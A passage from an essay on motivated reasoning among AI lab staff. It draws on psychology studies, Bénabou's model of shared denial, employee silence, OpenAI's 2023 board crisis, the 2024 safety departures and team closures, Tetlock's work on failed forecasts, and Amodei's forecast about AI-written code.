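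Her own caffeine study is more convincing. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who used a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who used little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Heavy and light users among the men did not differ. If heavy users had doubted the article merely because they knew more about caffeine, the men should have shown the same pattern.

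Bias can affect how people search their memory, what they choose to read, and how they judge what they have read. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) finds the clearest evidence for bias in judgment. People remember information that supports their views only slightly better than information that contradicts them. They generally prefer to read supporting information, but results vary a lot between studies. Some people seek out opposing evidence in order to rebut it, so an engineer who reads every critic of her lab is not necessarily open-minded.

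Kunda also describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study suggesting that it deters crime and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked. After reading a single study, people on both sides at first moved towards its conclusion, but they rejected unwelcome evidence once the researchers had given them a list of criticisms. If that applies to labs, colleagues matter a great deal, because a member who can't find a flaw in an unwelcome report will soon hear about one from a colleague.

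### Protecting a place in the group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studies identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group that matters to them. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that an ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate. But a citizen whose opinion differs from their group's can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes work. It therefore makes sense for each individual to believe what the group believes, although the result is disastrous if everyone does it. Few questions become signs of group membership in this way; Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example.

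Unlike Kahan's citizen, a lab employee will see the consequences of some of her beliefs. If she wrongly thinks a training run is working, she finds out when it fails. Her belief that her lab makes the world safer gets no such test, and her colleagues care about it much more. On Kahan's argument, we should expect little bias about the training run and more about the lab's effect on the world. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly report that motivated reasoning seems most common when information is ambiguous.

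Kahan and colleagues also asked whether being good with numbers protects people from this bias. They measured the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning both their ability to use numbers and their willingness to do so. Each participant then saw a table of invented results. For some it described a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the handgun problem:

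| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. Readers who compare raw counts instead of proportions can wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime, because 223, the number of cities with gun control where crime rose, is by far the largest number. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some participants, which made the opposite answer correct.

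Across all versions of the problem, 59% of people answered incorrectly. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version, which about three-quarters of the top tenth on the numeracy test answered correctly. Only 57% of the top tenth answered the handgun version correctly. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accepted the obvious answer when they liked it and did the difficult arithmetic when they didn't.

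Later studies mostly failed to find that numeracy makes the bias worse, which matters for AI labs because they employ many numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, gave the same numbers to 2,355 Americans, using five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and this gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate. This is the reverse of the original pattern, but the difference could be chance.

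Stagnaro and colleagues list one earlier successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had replicated their own finding and blamed failures elsewhere on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro's team therefore checked with one of the original researchers beforehand that their sample would be representative enough, which makes their result hard to dismiss.

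Numerical skill may still sometimes help people judge evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, also failed to reproduce the original finding. But when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs.

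The philosophical paper *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) adds that Kahan's own explanation involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning", because people who bother to do the sum do it properly. That's a fair objection to the label, but selective effort can still do a lot of harm. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 safety tests contain errors, of which ten make the model look safer than it is and ten make it look more dangerous. If the staff check only the disappointing results, they'll correct the second ten and leave the first ten in place. Every correction will be valid, but the results as a whole will still make the model look safer than it is.

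### Bias or different starting beliefs?

One claim about motivated reasoning is that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" among conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. In a much larger study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

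In *The Fairest Test*, a researcher recalls that "much to my surprise", beliefs often moved towards the evidence, even among sceptics. He also worried that the issues in such studies were too remote for anyone to defend hard. That worry matters for lab staff, some of whom have built careers on the belief in question. Still, the backfire effect is not strong enough evidence to predict that criticism will only harden a lab's staff. Staff can be biased even if there is no backfire effect, since a person can move towards the evidence but not far enough.

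A more basic objection is that much of what looks like motivated reasoning may have no motive behind it. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued this about climate change in 2019, pointing to differences in people's prior beliefs and in the sources they trust. Tappin and colleagues have similar doubts about experiments on politics, since news that suits a person's party usually also fits what that person already thought. Even Kahan accepts that protecting an identity can look just like judging evidence by prior beliefs.

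Judging a test by its result can be rational, even though it looks like bias. Suppose that 10% of safety tests are faulty, and that a faulty test reports danger half the time, whether or not the model is safe. The other tests are always right. An insider is 95% sure that a model is safe, an outsider is 50% sure, and a test reports danger. By Bayes' rule, the insider should now think there is a 53% chance that the test is faulty, and the outsider should think there is a 10% chance.

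But the test result should also have raised the insider's probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 50%, and the outsider's from 50% to 95%. If an insider finds fault with the test and remains 95% sure that the model is safe, her prior belief doesn't justify that confidence.

*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) separates the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believe. In four studies with 4,010 people, some participants rated the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited their side, while others rated the same research knowing the results. The first group's ratings served as a neutral benchmark for the second's. Preferences and prior beliefs, which were measured separately, each biased the ratings independently. Stagnaro and colleagues similarly found that political identity still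 made a difference of about 8 points after they accounted for prior beliefs.

Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they believe it. Measuring beliefs and desires separately still doesn't fully show which came first. Even so, the objection from prior beliefs now seems to be a reason to expect less motivated reasoning than the early studies suggested, and no longer a reason to doubt that it exists.

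### Paying people to be accurate

If people give biased answers because accuracy doesn't matter to them, paying for correct answers should reduce the bias. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) cites two 2015 studies in which payments or appeals to accuracy narrowed the gap between partisans.

In one experiment, researchers gave 3,050 Americans a table like Kahan's, but about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases, and offered about two-thirds of them a dollar for the right answer. Payment did not make people more accurate overall. Among the more numerate, the gap in accuracy between data that suited their politics and data that didn't was 15 points without payment and 9 with it, but this difference could have been due to chance. An unplanned analysis suggested that payment reduced bias among conservatives and increased it among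 the more numerate liberals, though that pattern might be a chance result of dividing the data into subgroups.

The task may explain part of the contrast with earlier work. People who already know an unwelcome fact can report it when paid to, but payment can't teach anyone to compare proportions. Chung and colleagues distinguish motivated learning, in which people absorb congenial facts more readily, from motivated responding, in which they understand the unwelcome fact but give the congenial answer anyway. Money offered only after people have seen the data can affect motivated responding much more easily than motivated learning.

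Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether lab employees believe what they say. An engineer who says publicly that a model will ship in March may believe it, or may know it won't and be supporting the team. Private bets on the date for real money would help distinguish the two.

A dollar is also tiny compared with the financial stake of an employee who owns shares in the lab. Those shares give her a reason to hope for good news even if she doesn't care about the mission. Kunda's definition of motivation covers any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money. Some researchers think such wishes bias people only when their identity is involved, but Hutmacher and colleagues regard the question as open. So biased optimism among staff doesn't by itself show that the mission caused it.

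### Covering for an employer and speaking up

The management researchers Blake Ashforth and Fred Mael brought the psychology of group identity into the study of organisations with *Social Identity Theory and the Organization* (1989). They argued that people who identify with an organisation experience its successes and failures as their own. They later developed a questionnaire in which people report whether criticism of their organisation feels like a personal insult. An employee who says it does has a motive to find the organisation's critics wrong, though her answer doesn't show that she will judge their criticism unfairly.

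In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell studied employees' willingness to act unethically for an employer, such as by exaggerating the quality of a product or hiding bad news from customers. In two field studies, employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to do such things, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. These were surveys, so they can't prove that identification caused the behaviour.

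Hiding a defect is different from failing to see it, because an employee who conceals bad news has judged the evidence correctly and then misled somebody. Training in how to weigh evidence won't help with that, but protecting whistleblowers might.

Attachment can also make people more willing to report problems. Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam surveyed 606 nurses in 30 workgroups for *Employee Silence on Critical Work Issues* (2008). Nurses who identified more with their workgroup, or felt more committed to their profession, were less likely to keep quiet about important problems. This effect was stronger in groups whose members thought decisions were made fairly. A nurse who cares about her ward has more reason to risk an awkward conversation than one who doesn't, but she also needs to expect a fair hearing.

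The psychologist Dominic Packer argued in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) that strongly identified members usually conform, but are also the people most likely to challenge a group norm that they think is harming the group. Weakly identified members who dislike the norm tend to drift away. On this account, a devoted member defends or criticises the organisation depending on what she thinks is good for it.

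### Loyalty to the mission and loyalty to the company

A member of a mission-driven company can be loyal to both the mission and the company, and these loyalties can conflict. OpenAI recognised this in its 2018 charter. It promised that if another careful project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An employee devoted to the mission should have welcomed that clause, but one devoted to OpenAI might have hoped the company would never have to act on it.

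Loyalty to a company and loyalty to its mission lead to different reactions to the same news. Suppose a lab breaks a promise to test a model before release. Someone whose identity depends on the company finds this painful to admit, while someone attached to the mission of safe AI can admit it quite easily, because it reflects badly on the managers and not on the mission. She may become a severe critic of the company because she still believes what it told her when she joined.

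A member's criticism can be biased too. If she sees herself as a guardian of the mission, she may accept a story about careless managers on weak evidence because it confirms that view of herself. Others should therefore check her claims, even when they go against her own interests.

A member's bias also depends on what they understand the mission to be. A delayed release is bad news for an employee who joined to cure diseases quickly, but it may be a relief to a colleague who joined because she thought AI was coming too fast to control. Both could identify equally strongly with "the mission" and be biased in opposite directions about the same release date.

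A member's loyalties to her company and to the mission often don't conflict, because she believes the company is the mission's best hope. Then anything that hurts the company seems to hurt the mission, so she has two reasons to doubt bad news about the company. This belief is an unusually important auxiliary assumption, because if she gives it up, she can keep her faith in the mission and still turn against the company or leave. It's also hard to test, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without her company.

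### What lab staff say about their motives

The journalist Jasmine Sun has conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs, the companies building the most capable AI. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises the motives she heard. Many researchers sincerely expect enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases, and think these justify near-term harm. Many also believe that somebody will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, whether or not they take part, and that they had better be at the frontier to influence the result. Others want a financial stake in the future for themselves and their families in case AI causes massive disruption.

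Sun asked people working in AI what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them said they had no idea, and many expected few jobs to be left. According to 80,000 Hours, some researchers also think there is a chance that AI will kill everyone. These views are evidence against the idea that attachment to the mission makes people deny unwelcome facts. But Sun describes the expectation of mass job losses as a "quiet consensus" in the industry, so a researcher can admit it without risking her place in the group. On Kahan's theory, asking her whether she should stop building AI would be more revealing.

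The belief that someone else will build the technology anyway deserves more attention than the hope that it will cure diseases. If the belief is true, one person's resignation changes little, and staying may do some good. A worried employee would also want it to be true, because it removes most of her responsibility for the outcome. Neither point settles whether she is biased. We would learn more by asking her beforehand what would change her mind, such as a credible agreement among the leading labs to slow down, and then seeing whether it did if it happened.

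Sun also says that "doomer", a term for people who fear disaster from AI, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She thinks this steers talented young people away from safety work, although technical safety research seems less affected. Low status is the kind of social penalty that Kahan's theory requires. It could bias what people believe or only what they are willing to say, and interviewers can't easily tell which. Off-the-record conversations at least reduce the bias in what people are willing to say.

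Her account is journalism and gives no counts. Some of the people she interviewed were friends or acquaintances, so it is not a sound basis for estimating how common each motive is. Surveys cover more people but are less relevant. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and found that 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents had all published at leading AI venues, but many did not work at frontier labs, and the survey did not measure how strongly they identified with an employer or a mission.

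None of the research described here measured both identification and updating among frontier-lab staff, so any claim that their mission biases them rests on analogy with voters, caffeine drinkers and nurses. A direct study would be fairly easy to design, though persuading a lab to take part would be harder. Researchers could measure employees' attachment to the company and to the mission separately, note the value of their shares, and record their forecasts before a planned release. They could then ask some staff to judge the method of a safety evaluation before seeing its result and others to judge it afterwards, as Celniker and Ditto did with political research.

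## How shared denial, silence and departures keep an organisation convinced

An organisation can stay confident in a plan even when many of its members take the evidence against the plan seriously. Some members find bad news harder to face because their colleagues are ignoring it. Others face it but say nothing, or they leave, and those who remain are more confident on average. Many people at OpenAI have stayed silent or left since 2023, though money, loyalty and ordinary turnover explain part of this.

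### Bénabou's model of shared denial

The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" in a 1972 study of disastrous policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou asks more narrowly when one person's denial makes a colleague's denial more likely.

In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it, good or bad. Each of them can face bad news, or suppress it by ignoring it, forgetting it or explaining it away. Each then decides whether to put effort into the project, which has a cost. At the end, each person receives:

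payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

Effort is 1 if a person continues and 0 if she stops. θ is the value of the project, which is lower after bad news. α is the weight on a person's own effort, so 1 − α measures how much her outcome depends on her colleagues.

People in the model also feel hope or dread while they wait for the result, which Bénabou calls anticipatory utility. Suppressing bad news lets them keep hoping but also leads them to work on a project they should abandon.

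Suppose that α is 0.2 for an engineer at a lab, and that the project is worth 10 if it is sound and −10 if it is flawed, because a flawed system would do serious harm. If bad news arrives and her colleagues accept it, they will stop work. If she accepts it too, she expects a payoff of 0. If she suppresses it, she believes that everyone is working on a sound project and expects 10, so denial raises the payoff she expects by 10.

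Now suppose her colleagues suppress the news and push ahead. If she faces it, she must expect 0.8 × −10 = −8, however sensibly she acts. If she suppresses it too, she can still expect 10. Denial now raises what she expects by 18, because her colleagues' actions have made the truth worse for her.

Denial lowers her real payoff by the same amount in both cases. Say it is 3, made up of 1 for wasted effort and 2 for her own contribution to the damage (0.2 × 10). If she values a point of hope at a quarter of a point of real payoff, the hope she gets from denial is worth 2.5 among realists, which is less than she loses, and 4.5 among deniers, which is more. Her evidence and character are the same in both cases. Her colleagues are in the same position, so the whole group can settle into realism or into denial. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion".

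Denial limits itself when other people's optimism does some good, because the more colleagues deny the bad news, the less each person gains by joining them. Suppose the news means only that the project is worth 2 instead of 10, perhaps because the product will be useful but dull. Colleagues who ignore the news and keep working now help the engineer. She can accept the news and still expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so denial raises her expectations by only 8.4, compared with 10 if they had stopped.

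These calculations assume that a denier is fully convinced. In Bénabou's main version, people know that they tend to suppress bad news, so denial only restores the confidence they had before the news arrived. An engineer who began 80% confident would then expect 6 among deniers instead of 10. Denial would raise her expectations by 14, and a quarter of that is 3.5, still more than the cost.

If Bénabou's model is right, denial in an AI lab should spread more easily about safety than about missed release dates, because a colleague who ignores signs of danger may hurt everyone, while one who works too hard on a late but harmless AI system does little damage. A delay could also be dangerous if the lab has borrowed heavily. Bénabou expects the worst delusions in ventures that combine new, complex technology with a small chance of disaster, and in groups whose members can't easily leave. AI researchers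 can usually find another job, which should make them less vulnerable. But a researcher who fears that AI will harm the whole world can't escape that harm by resigning, and Bénabou includes global problems such as climate change among those where denial can spread.

He also predicts that beliefs will spread down a hierarchy more than up it. A chief executive's mistake can put staff out of work, while one employee's mistake seldom threatens the chief executive, so staff have more reason to share their leader's denial. The Missoula sect was an exception. Its ordinary members stopped taking their leaders' dates seriously, perhaps because by then they had almost nothing to lose from another wrong date.

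### What the model assumes and what researchers have tested

Bénabou assumes that everyone sees the same news and that people have some control over what they notice and remember. He deliberately leaves out private information, so nobody in the model learns from what colleagues do. In a real lab, an engineer who sees experts carrying on calmly may reasonably conclude that they know something she doesn't. The assumption about hope matters less, because ignorance also spreads in a second version of the model, where people dislike learning about risks early and avoid finding out. There, it spreads when it adds to the risks that others bear.

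Experiments support the idea that people are biased about a group's prospects. In *Self-Serving Biases in Beliefs about Collective Outcomes*, Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2021) had students in Zurich compete for a prize by solving puzzles, either alone or in groups of six. The students then received a hint about whether they had won, which was right two-thirds of the time. Group members who were initially 20% to 80% confident of winning responded to good news 88% as strongly as Bayes' rule requires, and to bad news 60% as strongly. The figures for people working alone were 109% and 64%, so working in a group did not clearly make the bias worse. When group members with more extreme starting beliefs were included, the gap between their responses to good and bad news was no longer statistically significant.

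Some groups also traded an asset that paid out only if their own group had won. After a bad hint, the asset was worth about 33% of its full payout but traded at 64%. The market did not correct the members' optimism and may have made it worse.

A later version of the work, *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes* (Kogan, Schneider and Weber, 2025), attributes much of the bias to anticipatory utility rather than to a wish to think well of oneself. That is good evidence for Bénabou's starting assumption, but it doesn't test contagion. A test would have to vary whether one member's optimism hurts the others and check whether denial spreads only when it does.

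Bénabou's own evidence from business has a similar limit. He cites research showing that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble. Employees of the bank Bear Stearns still held 30% of its shares on its last day. These people apparently believed in what they were selling, and they lost a lot of money. But they could have reached that belief independently of one another, and contagion still seems to lack a direct test.

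### Why people who see a problem keep quiet

Employees can also judge the evidence correctly and tell nobody. Morrison (2014), in *Employee Voice and Silence*, defines silence as withholding suggestions, concerns or information about problems from someone higher in the organisation. An anonymous survey could distinguish silence from denial, because silent employees would report worries that deniers do not have.

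SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that employees stay silent more often out of apathy than fear. They doubt that speaking up will change anything, and they may eventually leave. NYU Stern describes three studies by Morrison and two colleagues, one of them a laboratory experiment, which found that people were more likely to withhold concerns when they felt they had little power at work. If a lab promises not to punish critics but never acts on what they say, it addresses their fear but still gives them little reason to speak up.

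Devotion to the work doesn't prevent silence either. In *Employee silence in health care*, Montgomery, Lainidi and Johnson (2023) ask why highly dedicated professionals keep quiet about issues they know to be serious. Programmes that encourage them to speak up have had disappointing results, which Montgomery and colleagues blame on an unsupportive culture. This is compatible with the survey in which more attached nurses were less likely to stay silent, since attachment may make one nurse more outspoken than another while the culture keeps all of them quieter than they should be.

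A manager who hears no complaints can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw, and that ten engineers would know about it if it did. If each engineer would independently report a flaw with a probability of 50%, hearing nothing should reduce his estimate to about 0.1%. If each would report it with a probability of 5%, the same silence should reduce his estimate only to 37%. He therefore needs to know how willing his engineers are to speak, but they have little reason to tell him.

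Legal agreements can stop people from speaking even after they leave. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and the company released former employees from the promise. Even an unused threat could have kept people quiet, which would have prevented remaining staff from learning why their colleagues had resigned.

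Dismissals can have the same effect, whatever the employer's reason. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking information. He says a memo he sent to the board about poor security was a major factor, but OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. Colleagues who can't tell which account is true may decide not to risk raising concerns themselves.

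In Bénabou's model, everyone may be better off if the organisation commits in advance to protecting dissenters, for example with rules for whistleblowers. Once bad news arrives, the people who most need to hear it may be the least willing to listen. He calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed.

### How departures change a group's average belief

Selection by exit is a change in a group's average belief caused by dissenters leaving, with no one changing their mind. Suppose a lab has 100 staff. Sixty of them put the risk of a disaster at 10% and forty put it at 50%, for an average of 26%. If twenty of those forty leave, the average among the remaining eighty is 20%.

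Hiring can increase the effect. If the lab replaces the twenty with people who put the risk at 10%, its average falls to 18%. Bénabou cites an economic model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it, so new staff may well be more confident than the people they replace.

The leavers can also lower the average at the organisation they join. If they join a safety group of twenty people who put the risk at 70%, the average there falls to 60%. Someone who surveyed both organisations before and after the move would find less worry in each, and might conclude that the whole field had become less worried. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same individuals over time, including those who change jobs.

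Departures can also make the worried staff who remain quieter, because their share of the lab has fallen from 40% to 25% and they may feel less able to change anything. But colleagues could treat the resignations as evidence and raise their own estimates. If the eighty remaining staff raised theirs by an average of six points, the lab's average estimate would return to 26%.

### The letter demanding Altman's return

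On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that a protest letter began with around 500 signatures. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of the 770 employees had signed by the end of Monday. The signatories threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, who returned within days.

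The signatories gave the mission as one of their reasons, telling the directors that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company", according to Silicon Republic. They also complained that the board had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The directors had a point, because OpenAI's non-profit board had a duty to the mission and not to the company's survival. But staff who believed that the company was the mission's best hope would have found the idea absurd.

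They also had financial reasons. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Employees also had fairly little to lose by threatening to resign. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the signatories as writing that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone.

Loyalty and social pressure are hard to separate here. Many staff admired Altman, and several posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But once most of the company had signed the letter, anyone who refused would have stood out. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

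The staff may also have been right to discount the board's accusation, since the directors gave them very little evidence for it. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary of the findings, the directors removed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

One would expect a nearly unanimous letter whether employees believed in the mission, wanted to protect their money as shareholders, or didn't want to let their friends down, so the letter is weak evidence for any of these explanations over the others. It would help to know whether employees with few shares signed as readily as those with many.

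The letter, too, can be explained without Bénabou's model, because people can coordinate without deluding themselves. If most of the staff were about to leave, the shares of anyone who stayed would lose much of their value, so each signature gave the others a financial reason to sign.

### The departures of 2024 and the "right to warn" letter

Several of OpenAI's most prominent safety researchers left the following year, for different reasons. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic, a rival lab. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. He then founded a competing company devoted to safe superintelligence.

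Other departures look more like ordinary turnover in an industry where experts are in great demand, and do not necessarily reflect any loss of faith. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but that OpenAI had supported such research. By the following February he had moved again, to a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who led safety work, left OpenAI in November and joined the same start-up.

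Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation in April is the strongest evidence of a change of mind, because neither money nor loyalty to the company can explain what he did. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He also refused to sign the promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI let him keep the shares after the policy became public.

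In June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements prevented staff from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help because many of the risks involved nothing illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to set up a way for staff to contact boards and regulators anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

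All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, so at least a few people inside the company were worried and afraid to say so openly. With only thirteen signatories, all volunteers, we can't tell how common this was. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was essential, and that staff could already raise concerns through an anonymous hotline.

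That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI at OpenAI had fallen from about thirty to sixteen. He was a critic giving his own estimate, and some of those people may have left for better offers. If his figures are roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of the group most likely to worry about the risks of such AI, while the rest of the company was growing fast. Average concern within the company therefore probably fell, but we can't say by how much, because nobody has published the private risk estimates of those who left and those who stayed.

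### The disbanded safety teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it and promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. In October it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for human-level AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish.

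The next team OpenAI disbanded was smaller and had a different job. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI describing the team's work as keeping AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Platformer describes a team that promoted the company's mission, which sounds closer to communications than to safety research. If Platformer's description is right, disbanding the team is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles dangerous models.

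OpenAI also rewrote its mission statement six times in nine years and dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Staff who had joined for the old wording had more reason to mind losing a safety team than those who joined for the new one.

Believers in the mission could have closed these teams because safety researchers may have more influence if they work alongside the people building the models. Commercial pressure could have led to the same decision, since a separate safety team uses computing power and can delay products. Two of the three teams also lost their leaders at about the time they closed, which often happens in ordinary reorganisations. Three closures in under two years do suggest that OpenAI placed less value on separate safety teams, but how strongly they suggest this depends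 on how often it closed teams unrelated to safety.

In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety with research, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of that month OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added OpenAI's denial. The company said the team still existed, and that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain.

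Both sides agree that separate people are responsible for separate risks. Constantin objects that no single team now assesses all the risks together, which would matter if a model showed moderate warning signs in several areas but no alarming ones. On OpenAI's account, Jain would be responsible for noticing that pattern.

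## How labs and forecasters explain missed milestones

Forecasters usually explain a failed forecast in a way that leaves their wider view intact. Several AI forecasters have done this since 2025. Some were partly right, because much of what they had predicted arrived later. The original dates were still wrong, but a late arrival can show that abandoning the view behind them would also have been a mistake.

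### Tetlock's study of experts who were wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or growing stronger.

For some questions, Tetlock also asked experts in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own theory was right, and how likely if the main rival theory was right. Those answers give the likelihood ratio, so he could work out how much each expert's confidence should change. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her theory. She thinks a government has a 70% chance of surviving if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. If the government falls, the likelihood ratio by her own figures is 0.30 / 0.70, and her confidence should drop to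 63%. If she now says 77%, she has moved 3 of the required 17 points.

Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts failed revised their beliefs much less than their own earlier probabilities required. Those he called hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, were the most resistant. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, did better. CXO Advisory notes in a summary of Tetlock's book that the media prefer to quote hedgehogs, who sound more decisive. The AI forecasts that reach the public may therefore come disproportionately from people who are slow to revise them.

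Tetlock used the term "belief-system defences" for the reasons experts gave for not changing their minds when their forecasts failed. Some said they had only got the timing wrong. Others said the outcome they predicted had nearly happened. Someone who had expected Soviet hardliners to keep power, for example, could point out how close the coup of August 1991 came to succeeding. Others blamed an outside shock, or said they had made the right mistake, since it is better to overestimate a danger than to miss it.

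Any of these defences may be true, but experts used them selectively. Tetlock (1998) reports in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* that experts rejected claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims threatened their account of the past, but accepted similar claims when it suited them. Readers can therefore ask whether a forecaster would say "I was nearly wrong" after a success as readily as "I was nearly right" after a failure.

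### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from being able to.

His choice of twenty years was typical. Among the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and so did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes a forecaster's work seem relevant while postponing any test until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala consider their figures only weak evidence that experts prefer this range. They found no support for another popular theory, that experts expect AI to arrive just before they die, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within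 five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Some recent forecasts are much easier to test, because they give dates only months away.

### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within a year (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it.

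The forecast's six months ended in September. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys gives only a rough estimate, but the industry-wide figure was clearly far below the forecast 90%.

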